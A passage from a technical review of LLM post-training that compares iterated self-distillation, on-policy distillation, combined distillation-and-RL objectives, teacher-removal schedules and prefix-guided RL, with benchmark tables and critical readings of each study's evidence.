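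### Agents that get worse with each cycle

Repeating distillation can also undo its benefits. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from their own past attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text world. After each attempt, the model writes a summary. The teacher is the same model given this summary, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without it. At the end of each cycle, the student becomes the next teacher.

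They repeated the cycle three times with two existing methods, SDPO and OEL. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 57.0% of unfamiliar household tasks.

| Method | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 | After cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original versions of OEL and SDPO, the first cycle improved the model, but by the third it performed worse than the untrained model. An experiment that stopped after one cycle would have missed this decline. Across two model sizes and three sets of tasks, OEL ended below its first-cycle result in all six cases and SDPO in five.

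Jin, Xu and colleagues trace part of the collapse to the teacher getting worse at using the summaries. The training objective improves the model's behaviour without a summary but does nothing to preserve its ability to use one, and both depend on the same weights. When the researchers tested successive models with a fixed set of summaries, success declined from cycle to cycle, so each student had a worse teacher than the previous student did.

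ReSAIL distils only the 5% of steps at which the summary most changes the teacher's predictions, and balances the loss so that no single attempt dominates. It also adds a KL penalty that keeps the student's behaviour with a summary close to the teacher's. With OEL on the smaller Qwen3-4B, selection and balancing alone gave a success rate of 60.4% on unfamiliar tasks after one cycle, but this fell to 45.6% by the third. With the penalty, the rate rose from 57.3% to 67.2%. Across all settings, ReSAIL raised the success rate after the third cycle by an average of 22.5 percentage points. In one measurement, it used about 23% more training resources.

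Penalizing changes in the student's behaviour when it had no summary worked almost as well, reaching 65.9%. The 1.3-point difference is smaller than the variation between sampling runs, so much of the benefit may come from limiting drift in general. Preserving the use of summaries mattered more when the researchers tested the models with summaries, giving an advantage of about eight points.

These cycles contain no RL between rounds of distillation, so no reward corrects the student's errors before it becomes a teacher. Training only on successful attempts provides some protection. When Qwen3-8B was trained this way, its success rate on the unfamiliar household tasks rose slowly to 63.8% over three cycles, but on a crafting task it fell to 58.7%, below the untrained model's 64.0%. All the agents continued from their previous weights, so the experiments don't show whether returning to the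 original model in each cycle would have prevented the collapse.

### Handing a distilled model over to RL

The next RL run can fail even when distillation has worked. *Balanced Actor Initialization* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) applied RL to a model that had learned long reasoning from a stronger teacher's examples. The model's answers became much shorter within the first few steps and did not regain their length in 3,000 steps. The reward fell at first, then climbed back and often passed its starting level, so the run would have seemed to recover if judged by reward alone.

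RL lowered the distilled model's average over nine benchmarks from 53.6 to 51.5. Its score on open-ended requests fell from 34.6 to 16.0. Zheng and colleagues think the model learned to give short answers because the reward model, which was trained on human preferences, scored them highly. This failure might not occur in reasoning cycles that use a checker to reward only correct answers.

Their remedy is to average weights before RL begins. They combined the distilled model in equal parts with another model fine-tuned to follow instructions, then mixed the result with the pre-trained model:

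θ_start = α × θ_base + (1 − α) × θ_SFT.

This scales down the changes made by SFT, so the starting point lies between the base model and the fine-tuned one. With α at 0.1, the average after RL was 55.2. Training was most stable with α at 0.5 or 0.6, with answers growing steadily longer, but the score on open-ended requests was lower. Some of the improvement may also come from the instruction-following model, which the run that collapsed did not include.

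Limits on answer length can cause a similar loss. Zhipu tested this on a smaller model that had learned during SFT to write answers of up to 64,000 tokens. RL with shorter limits made the model lose this ability, and a final RL stage at the full length did not restore it. Using the full limit from the start of RL gave better results.

The choice of SFT checkpoint can also mislead, as Liu and colleagues' overtrained mathematics model shows. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

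| Starting model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 10.8 | 20.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| 32 passes, then repaired towards the base model | 8.1 | 19.7 |

The model that scored highest before RL scored lowest after it. The repair lowered the score by 3.7 points at first, but the repaired model made up the loss during RL. Most of the benefit came from averaging the overtrained weights equally with the base model's, which raised the final score from 17.5 to 19.3. The full repair helped even the model with two passes of SFT on unfamiliar tasks, though it lowered that model's mathematics score after RL from 20.0 to 18.9.

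Thirty-two passes are far more than most developers would use, but milder SFT can cause the same problem. In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) found that the checkpoint with the highest test score often does not give the best result after RL. The model moves too far from the base model's range of answers before it shows the usual signs of overfitting. They got better results by stopping SFT when the answers were most varied, as measured by entropy and the overlap between samples.

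The choice of SFT examples affects the result after RL, as does the number of passes over them. Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, report that training on short examples may raise the score after SFT but often leads to a worse result after RL than training on examples of varied length. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such reversals to a mismatch between the policy that wrote the examples and the student, which must learn from its own answers once RL begins. Its method weights the SFT loss to correct for this mismatch, and raised pass@8 on AIME 2025 by up to 30 percentage points after RL. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps entropy higher during SFT. Models trained this way improved more slowly at the start of RL than models trained with ordinary SFT, but later overtook them.

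These findings complicate the central step of Zhipu's cycle, which replaces the cold-start data with the RL model's responses. The resulting student may well score higher, but its score only weakly predicts how much further RL will improve it. RL has probably also lowered the entropy of the policy that produced the responses, so a student that copies them closely may explore little in the next round of RL. Liu and colleagues note that developers often have to start RL from several SFT checkpoints to find the best one, which is expensive, and that the best checkpoint can change with the RL settings.

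## 2025 and 2026: teachers that score the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, whereas in the cycles of RL and SFT the student learns from text that its teacher wrote. On-policy distillation applies the kickstarting setup to language models. By 2026, developers were using it to copy RL-trained policies, prepare models for RL and merge specialist models.

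### How on-policy distillation works

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), by a US AI company, describes four steps:

1. The student samples answers to a batch of prompts and records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability with which it would have chosen the same token at that point. It writes nothing itself.
3. Each token gets the advantage log T(a) − log S(a), where T(a) and S(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities.
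4. An ordinary policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage.

Suppose the student chose a token to which it gave a 60% probability. The advantage is +0.41 if the teacher gave that token 90%, and −2.48 if the teacher gave it 5%. The average advantage over the student's choices is −D(S‖T), so the update reduces the reverse KL divergence, while kickstarting reduces the forward one. The advantage does not include a token's effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab also tried including those effects and found no improvement.

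In one example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. GRPO would have given every token in the response the same advantage.

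SFT also gives feedback on every token, but only in contexts that appear in the teacher's text. A student that makes an early mistake must then continue from text unlike anything in its training, a problem Parisotto and colleagues addressed in game agents. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, including its mistakes. It also doesn't need the student to succeed first, which is why *What Broke & Why* recommends it for tasks too hard for RL.

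According to *What Broke & Why*, the teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens, and the loss must exclude text returned by tools. A student that cannot yet produce usable attempts needs a cold start. Reverse KL is another reason for a cold start, because tokens the student almost never writes are almost never scored. Thinking Machines Lab therefore usually starts with SFT, which can make new tokens likely, and then uses distillation to select among them.

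### What it costs

Thinking Machines Lab reproduces a comparison from the developers of Qwen3, who gave an 8-billion-parameter model either RL or on-policy distillation after SFT:

| Training after SFT | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |

In its own experiment, the company started with a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from the SFT results suggests that SFT would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less computation than SFT would have if the SFT examples already existed, and about 30 times less if a teacher had to write them.

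The SFT side of this comparison is an extrapolation, and neither figure includes the cost of training the teacher.

### Copying an RL-trained model into its starting point

Another experiment from Thinking Machines Lab is more relevant to restarts. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the resulting model to teach the original base model. RL had taken 70 steps to reach its final AIME score. The student reached that score in fewer than 10 steps, and its divergence from the teacher fell almost to zero. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less computation than RL. When trained on a single calculus problem, with 256 answers per step, the student approximately matched its teacher on AIME after 20 steps.

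Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as a sign that RL spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that copying the strategy afterward takes little. Rusu and colleagues speculated along similar lines in 2015, noting that a student needs to represent only the final policy. If this holds for longer RL runs, returning to the base model adds little computation to a training cycle. But the company did not resume RL on the student, so the experiment provides no evidence that the student could surpass its teacher.

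*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, reports a similar run with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The teacher had gone through five steps of RL, and the student started from the checkpoint before those steps. After five steps of distillation without reward, the average length of the student's answers to held-out problems fell from 14,070 tokens to 6,132, while accuracy went from 84.0% to 85.2%.

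In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined what such a student learns. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the two teachers were versions of that model further trained with RL. With the better-documented teacher, the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. The student's advantage over the original model shrank as the number of attempts per problem grew, and was gone at 256 attempts.

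The researchers then looked for problems that only a distilled student could solve. For each candidate, they drew 768 more answers from the original model and checked the reasoning by hand. In every case, either the original model also found a valid solution or the student's solution was invalid. The original model could solve 73 of the problems, and the two distilled students solved 65 and 63 of those 73. Only the original model got extra attempts, so these counts may exaggerate what the students lost.

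Distillation mainly made the student more reliable on problems that the original model could already solve. With the same teacher, success rates rose on 91% of those problems. One would expect this from reverse KL on the student's own samples, but the teachers may also have had no new solutions to pass on.

### When high scores go to bad text

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. Cui, Yan and colleagues found a case in which that was not enough to ensure good answers. They used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base without prior SFT. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the student's answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

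Before training began, the teacher already gave its highest average scores to the student's overlong and repetitive answers. This is likely because once a passage has repeated several times, another repetition is easy to predict, even for a model that would never have started repeating. The training loss did not reveal the problem, since it fell as smoothly as in the successful runs.

Leaving out answers that hit the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with the same teacher. SFT before distillation also helped, because the student then produced fewer bad answers for distillation to reinforce. A teacher's own performance thus does not reliably predict how well it will score a weak student's text.

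### Adding the teacher to the reward

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, combined on-policy distillation with GRPO in a single objective:

J = J_GRPO − β × D(S‖T).

This is the kickstarting loss with its sign reversed and the divergence taken in the other direction, and β corresponds to λ. In the main schedule, β starts at 0.005, falls by 0.00005 per step and stays at 0.001 from step 80.

The student had 1.5 billion parameters and had already had some RL training, and the teacher had 7 billion. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the student initially averaged 51.4 and the teacher 72.5. SFT on the teacher's answers left the student almost unchanged at 51.5. RL alone raised its average to 54.6, and on-policy distillation alone raised it to 56.1. Combining RL and distillation raised it to 56.8 with β fixed at 0.002 and to 57.2 with the falling schedule. The schedule's 0.4-point advantage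 is weak evidence for it by itself, but a β fixed at 0.005 did visibly worse during training, with rapidly lengthening answers and lower reward.

Training collapsed early when Xu and colleagues added the teacher's scores for a whole answer to its final reward and computed GRPO's advantages from the sum. Combining the signals this way reduces the teacher's feedback to one number per answer, so it loses the information about individual tokens.

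Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, removed the separate teacher term. In their method, Distilled RL, reward alone determines whether an answer is reinforced, and the teacher only affects how the reinforcement is divided among its tokens. For a correct answer, the method:

1. divides the teacher's probability for each token by the student's,
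2. clips this ratio to between 1/3 and 3, and
3. divides the ratios by their geometric mean, so that the resulting weights multiply to 1.

Each token's advantage is the answer's GRPO advantage times the token's weight. If an answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.8 and the weights are 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. With a GRPO advantage of 1.73, the first token's advantage is 3.46 and the last token's is 0.87.

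Wrong answers keep their ordinary GRPO advantages. These are negative, so a larger weight on a token that has high probability under the teacher would push the student away from the teacher. Applying the weights to wrong answers too lowered the average score of Qwen3-4B by 8.8 points. Leaving out the division by the geometric mean lowered it by 1.5 points.

The table shows average scores on ten mathematics benchmarks. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RL, scored 58.98.

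| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.33 | 39.86 | 31.70 |
| On-policy distillation | 55.97 | 44.81 | 35.27 |
| RL | 57.40 | 44.76 | 36.86 |
| Both losses added with equal weight | 56.38 | 44.89 | 36.54 |
| Distilled RL | 58.96 | 46.50 | 40.00 |

Adding the two losses gave Qwen3-4B a lower score than RL alone, and performance declined late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that distillation keeps the student near a local optimum. A simpler explanation is that the constant weight on the teacher limited the student, as it did in the 2018 experiments. Wang and colleagues did not test reducing the weight during training, so the table doesn't show that Distilled RL is better than a well-scheduled kickstarting loss. The best Qwen3-4B student only matched its teacher.

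A teacher's accuracy did not fully determine how well its student performed. Wang and colleagues trained a second teacher with a penalty for long answers. It scored 58.92, almost the same as the first teacher, and its answers were about 14% shorter. Its student reached only 56.88, probably because a smaller model needs intermediate steps that this teacher had learned to skip.

One version of KDRL applies the teacher term only to wrong answers, and it matched the accuracy of the full version with shorter outputs. Distilled RL uses the teacher only on correct answers. These results are compatible because KDRL pulls the student directly towards the teacher's tokens, while Distilled RL can only strengthen or weaken an update that comes from reward. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) tests where the teacher helps instead of relying on a fixed rule. It takes a trial step towards the teacher,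 samples new answers to estimate at which tokens following the teacher would raise the reward, undoes the step, and repeats it with those tokens weighted more heavily.

### When to drop the teacher

In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the teacher's schedule in a language model. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model used to score the answers. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student's initial model that could read the rubric, while the student saw only the question. Training combined GRPO with a teacher term weighted at 0.01.

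In the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on medicine, the teacher loss fell from 0.55 to 0.18 by step 150, then stayed flat. The student's lead over a model trained with RL alone reached 2.9 points by step 110 and grew no further while the teacher remained. The researchers based a stopping rule on this pattern. The rule compares the average teacher loss over the last 20 steps with the average over the previous 20, and removes the teacher once the decrease has stayed below 5% for five comparisons in a row. They chose the rule's settings using only this run, and it removed the teacher between steps 122 and 171 in all four combinations of model size and subject.

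One experiment tested the effect of removal itself by continuing training in four ways from the same checkpoint at step 200. Gains are measured relative to the average score just before the four runs split.

| Teacher after step 200 | Gain by steps 360–390 |
|---|---|
| Removed | 5.06 |
| Kept, with weight reduced to 0.003 | 4.11 |
| Replaced once by a copy of the current student | 3.76 |
| Kept at full weight | 2.88 |

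All four runs share the same history, so this is a cleaner comparison than the 2018 schedules, although each version ran only once. Removal did not help immediately, and the four runs stayed within 0.8 points of one another over the first 60 steps.

The exact step at which the teacher was removed mattered less than removing it. Models trained without the teacher after steps 140, 171 and 200 scored 45.8, 46.8 and 46.4 on the final test, compared with 44.2 for the model trained with the teacher throughout and 42.2 for RL alone. Each setup was run only once, so the differences between the three removal times could be chance.

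Schmitt and colleagues' λ experiments also favoured withdrawing the teacher early, but there a constant teacher weight left the student well below an agent trained without a teacher. In RELAY, the permanent teacher still helped. Its weight was small, and its policy was far better than the student's. The teacher, which could see the rubric, scored 90.5, while the student scored 40.4 at step 140. The student therefore stopped benefiting while it was still far behind the teacher, presumably because much of the teacher's advantage came from information the student could not see. This suggests that a developer should track whether the student is still moving closer to the teacher, rather than whether the teacher is still better.

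*π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gradually reduced the weight given to the teacher but never removed it. It trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. An examiner model searches for facts and writes a question based on them. The teacher sees the record of these searches, which shows how to reach the answer, but the student does not. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves along with the student.

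The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three rounds, setting λ, the weight on the teacher term, to 0.1, 0.03 and 0.03. The model's scores on seven question sets added up to 277.2, compared with 268.4 for the best of five constant weights and 265.5 for training without the teacher term.

The 8.8-point lead over the best constant weight is weaker evidence for a falling weight than it seems. Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, accounts for 6.4 of those points, or eight more correct answers. The lead averages 0.4 points on the other six sets. The falling schedule and the constant weight of 0.1 were identical in the first round, yet their totals differed by 1.3 points, which gives some idea of the variation between runs.

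Other methods reduce the teacher's influence in different ways. *GIFT* (2026) ranks tokens by how well the teacher's gradient matches the gradient from reward, and gradually lowers the share of tokens the teacher influences from 100% to zero. Zheng, Sun and colleagues also describe RetireOPD, a method for training agents. It removes the teacher once the gap between teacher and student stops shrinking and the student's success rate reaches 90% of the teacher's.

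### Distillation as preparation for RL

Distillation can also end before RL begins. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three starting points for the same RL procedure: the original student, the student after SFT on a larger model's correct answers, and the student after on-policy distillation from that larger model. They used an 8-billion-parameter text model and a model of the same size that also accepts images. The scores are averages over eight text benchmarks and twenty benchmarks with images.

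| Starting point | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images, before RL | Images, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 36.48 | 51.90 | 58.83 | 61.68 |
| After SFT | 37.75 | 47.48 | 52.90 | 61.33 |
| After on-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 | 60.66 | 63.02 |

In the text experiment, distillation raised the student's score by only half a point, but the distilled student's lead over the original grew to 7.3 points after RL. The SFT model started highest and finished lowest, so the score before RL was again misleading.

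Pass@k did not predict the result either. With 64 attempts, the original text model solved 80.4% of a set of training problems and the distilled one solved 80.0%. The clearest measured difference between distillation and SFT was in entropy at words typical of reasoning, which was 1.05 after distillation and 0.24 after SFT, compared with 0.97 for the original model. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation brought the student closer to the teacher's probabilities while leaving alternatives for RL to explore. The loss of exploration would explain why SFT did badly, but not why distillation improved on the original model, whose entropy was almost as high.

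The direction of the KL divergence also mattered. In the experiment with images, a student distilled with forward KL scored slightly lower before RL than one distilled with reverse KL (60.17 against 60.66), but higher after RL (64.87 against 63.02). It had also kept more entropy. Kickstarting's original choice of forward KL may therefore suit a student that will go on to RL. With either direction, training on the student's own text gave better final results than training on the teacher's.

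Dong and colleagues matched the RL settings but not the total computation. They stopped each RL run when it showed signs of instability, so some of the advantage might come from longer stable training. Their teacher was a different model with four times as many parameters, so the results support distillation as preparation for RL in general, but not restarting from a stalled model of the same size.

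### Restoring lost skills and merging specialists

Large models often go through several training stages, and each can weaken skills the model learned earlier. In GLM-5 (2026), the successor to the GLM-4.5 series, Zhipu used on-policy distillation between stages to recover those skills, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this use on a small scale. It trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which the model could not have seen, then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts.

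| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions without erasing the new knowledge. The student keeps its new weights and relearns an old policy, which is the reverse of a restart, where a new policy is copied into old weights. A developer might prefer this to returning to the base model if they want to keep knowledge that would be hard to transfer through examples.

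SFT on a model's own answers is a poor substitute for on-policy distillation. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on text the model had just generated, it became worse at following instructions. Each batch is a finite sample that differs slightly from the model's probabilities, so training on it changes the model, even though in theory there is nothing to learn. The text then comes from an earlier version of the model, which makes further training on it off-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this drift by drawing new text from the current student and scoring it with a fixed teacher.

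The same procedure can merge several specialist teachers into one model, as in DeepSeek-V4. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, each trained for its own domain, according to Hugging Face's overview *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

The cloud-computing company VESSL AI summarises the case for merging specialist models through on-policy distillation. Averaging the specialists' weights may fail to reproduce their skills, SFT on their answers leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes, and RL on several domains risks interference or forgetting. With on-policy distillation, separate teams can train the specialists in parallel, and the student still learns from its own text. These are reasons for the design, not results of a controlled comparison. The merged student also depends on every teacher scoring unfamiliar text sensibly. Teachers do not always do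 so, as the repetitive answers in Cui, Yan and colleagues' experiment show.

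## 2025 and 2026: does the restart escape a local optimum?

A restarted model that outscores its teacher has usually had more training, cleaner examples and harder problems, as well as new weights. To credit the new weights, an experimenter would have to show that the restarted model beats three rivals, each given the same problems and the same total computation:

- the old model, trained further with RL
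- a model reset to the same starting weights and trained with RL, but without a teacher
- the old model, fine-tuned on the same filtered answers as the restarted one and then trained with RL

If the restarted model beats the longer-trained model, that rules out extra training and harder problems as the explanation. Beating the untaught model shows that the copied behaviour matters as well as the reset. The fine-tuned old model is the most demanding comparison because it gets everything except new weights. The total computation has to include sampling and filtering the answers. The old model also needs well-chosen settings, since a bad learning rate alone can cause a plateau.

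If the restarted network won all three comparisons, that would show that new weights help, but either a local optimum or lost plasticity could explain the result. Training the old network on an unrelated task would help tell which. If it learns the task as fast as a fresh network does, its plasticity is intact and a local optimum is the more likely cause. New weights would also help escape a local optimum only if it depended on the old ones. In the left–right problem, the local optimum is in the policy itself, so a new network that copies the policy exactly gets stuck too.

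### Which rivals the earlier experiments included

| Rival of the restarted model | Experiments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The old model, trained further | XLand's fifth generation, AdA's second network, ITER, Chen and colleagues' second batch | The restarted model did better, though in one ITER game only on new levels |
| A fresh network without a teacher | Kickstarting, AdA's large network | The taught network did better when the teacher's influence ended early |
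| The old weights, fine-tuned on filtered answers | ReST-EM | About equal on the training task; the restarted model did better on unfamiliar programming problems |
| None | DeepSeek-R1, *GLM-4.5*'s agents | Unknown |

No experiment in the table compares the restarted student with all three alternatives. AdA's second network comes closest, lacking only a comparison with the fine-tuned old network. A reset without a teacher would roughly have repeated the old agent's first 25 billion frames, and the student scored much higher than the old agent did even after twice that many. Among the language-model experiments, Chen and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled, but it is only indirect evidence about ordinary RL.

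### Copying restores the gain

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (May 2025), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues isolated the copying step in language models. They used two small Qwen2.5 base models and a version of each trained with RL on mathematics. They sampled 256 answers to each of 7,500 training problems, kept up to eight correct ones per problem, and used these for SFT. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems.

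| Model before SFT | Source of the correct answers | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No SFT | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| Base | Base model | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Base | RL-trained model | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| RL-trained | No SFT | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| RL-trained | RL-trained model | 74.4% | 64.4% |

Training the smaller base model on the RL-trained model's answers raised its accuracy by 11.6 points, while training it on its own correct answers raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Both sets of answers had passed the same check, so filtering alone does not explain the difference. RL must have changed how the model solves problems in a way that another model can learn from examples. On the training problems, however, training the base model on its own answers raised accuracy from 64.0% to 74.7%, so it had mostly learned those particular problems.

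The copy regains the performance that RL had achieved but does not clearly exceed it. It ends 0.6 points below its teacher at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.9 points above at 3 billion. Differences this small mean little, since the paper's own scores for the smaller base model on the same test differ by 2 points (62.6% in one place and 60.6% in another).

The last row is a version of the most demanding comparison, since it applies the same kind of SFT to the old weights. The starting point made almost no difference. The smaller model scored 74.2% when started from the base model and 74.4% from the RL-trained one, and the larger scored 64.5% and 64.4%. New weights therefore brought no advantage immediately after copying. They could still respond better to further RL, but Kim and colleagues did not resume RL training.

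Their 3-billion-parameter models would suit that test well, because accuracy during RL had levelled off after peaking at step 150 and the whole run took only 225 steps. The test would resume RL from the copy in the base model and compare the result with three alternatives: resuming RL from the RL-trained model, resuming it from that model's fine-tuned version, and repeating the original run from the base model.

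### Plateaus that ended without new weights

Some plateaus come from the training settings. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with a learning rate that fell towards zero, and its progress stopped. When they resumed from the plateau checkpoint for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 0.300 to 0.408. They conclude that the plateau came from the falling learning rate, not from a limit on what the model could learn.

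Those two numbers are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they appear. Du and colleagues label the 0.300 result "base", and the model at the end of the shorter RL run scored 0.308, so the gain after the plateau is probably nearer 0.100. The reported fractions fit a test of 120 problems, on which a gain of 0.100 is 12 problems and could be partly chance. Formatting improved much more clearly, with the share of answers in the required format rising from 0.533 after the shorter run to 0.983 after the longer one. Because the reward required that format, training reward could rise a lot without better mathematics.

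*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* reported the opposite adjustment, in which a lower learning rate revived a stalled Atari agent. In both cases, a restart with a new learning-rate schedule would also have ended the plateau, and an observer could easily have credited the new weights rather than the new schedule.

*GLM-4.5* reports an experiment on a smaller model in which two RL runs differed only in their second-stage problems. One run switched to problems that a model had failed in eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Its score on AIME 2024 kept rising, while the run that stayed with moderately difficult problems levelled off. Zhipu attributes the difference to the moderate problems becoming too easy for the model to learn from.

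Zhipu's agent cycle introduces harder tasks at the same time as a new SFT model. If harder problems alone can restart progress, as this result suggests, then improvement after a restart does not show that the old weights were stuck. But the experiment used mathematics problems and a different model, so it does not show how much of the agents' improvement came from the harder tasks.

A plateau can also end when the old model gets new examples, as it did with Self-Steered Reasoner.

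### Starting partway through a solution

Two methods from early 2026 instead give the model the beginning of a correct solution, let it write the rest, and apply RL only to the part it wrote. Neither method trains the model to imitate the given text, and both continue from its existing weights.

The 20-step problem shows why this helps. Suppose a student gets each choice right half the time. If the first 15 choices are already made correctly, it succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) instead of once in a million attempts, which is frequent enough for RL to work. Once it gets each of the last five choices right 95% of the time, it can start after ten correct choices and still succeed about 2.4% of the time. The student learns the sequence from back to front, whereas a teacher that scores the student's own attempts teaches it roughly from front to back.

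Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their version PrefixRL in *Reuse your FLOPs*. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling from the model until it produced one correct solution to each. They cut each solution short at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gave 3,000 partly solved problems. They then ran RL on these and the 1,000 original problems.

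With total computation held equal, including the long search for solutions, PrefixRL reached a given training reward about twice as fast as SFT on the same solutions followed by RL. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 percentage points higher. In a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the lead was about 30 points. On AIME 2025 and two other sets of competition problems, the Llama model trained with PrefixRL beat the alternatives by more than ten points.

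Even when the model trained only on partly solved problems, what it learned carried over to problems without a given beginning. It also did more than memorise the given beginnings. For one problem, the starting model used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of those beginnings mentioned, in about 90% of its attempts. During RL it gradually replaced this approach with one based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which it had used in fewer than 2% of attempts at the start. A model can therefore abandon a dominant strategy for a rare one without restarting from new weights, at least when it gets enough reward to compare the two.

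SFT on the same solutions sharply lowered the model's entropy, which fell as low as 0.01 during the subsequent RL. Cycles of RL and distillation could lose exploration in the same way, but this comparison doesn't fully test them because the SFT data had only one solution per problem, generated by the starting model rather than by one that RL had already improved. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger set of solutions might prevent the loss of exploration.

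POPE, or privileged on-policy exploration, gives the model the beginning of a reference solution, such as one written by a person. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest beginning of each problem's solution from which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these beginnings. The model had failed to solve the 256 hard training problems in 128 attempts each. The table shows how well it solved them without help after training.

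| RL training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Running SFT on the reference solutions before RL made virtually no more of the hard problems solvable than RL alone. Human solutions are often brief and differ from the model's own way of reasoning, so this finding may not apply to answers from an RL-trained version of the same model.

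The table also shows that adding easy problems made the model worse at the hard ones, the kind of interference that *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* describes. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference, a term from earlier RL research, and argue that it causes plateaus. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the share of problems that a model failed in all 16 attempts fell at first during ordinary RL, then rose. By about step 150, the model could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before RL. Average reward can flatten when such gains and losses cancel out, even though the model is not at a local optimum. Changing the mixture of problems, or adding guidance as POPE does, removes much of the interference without a restart.

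### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Whether repeated cycles can keep improving a model also depends on what RL contributes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL methods mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

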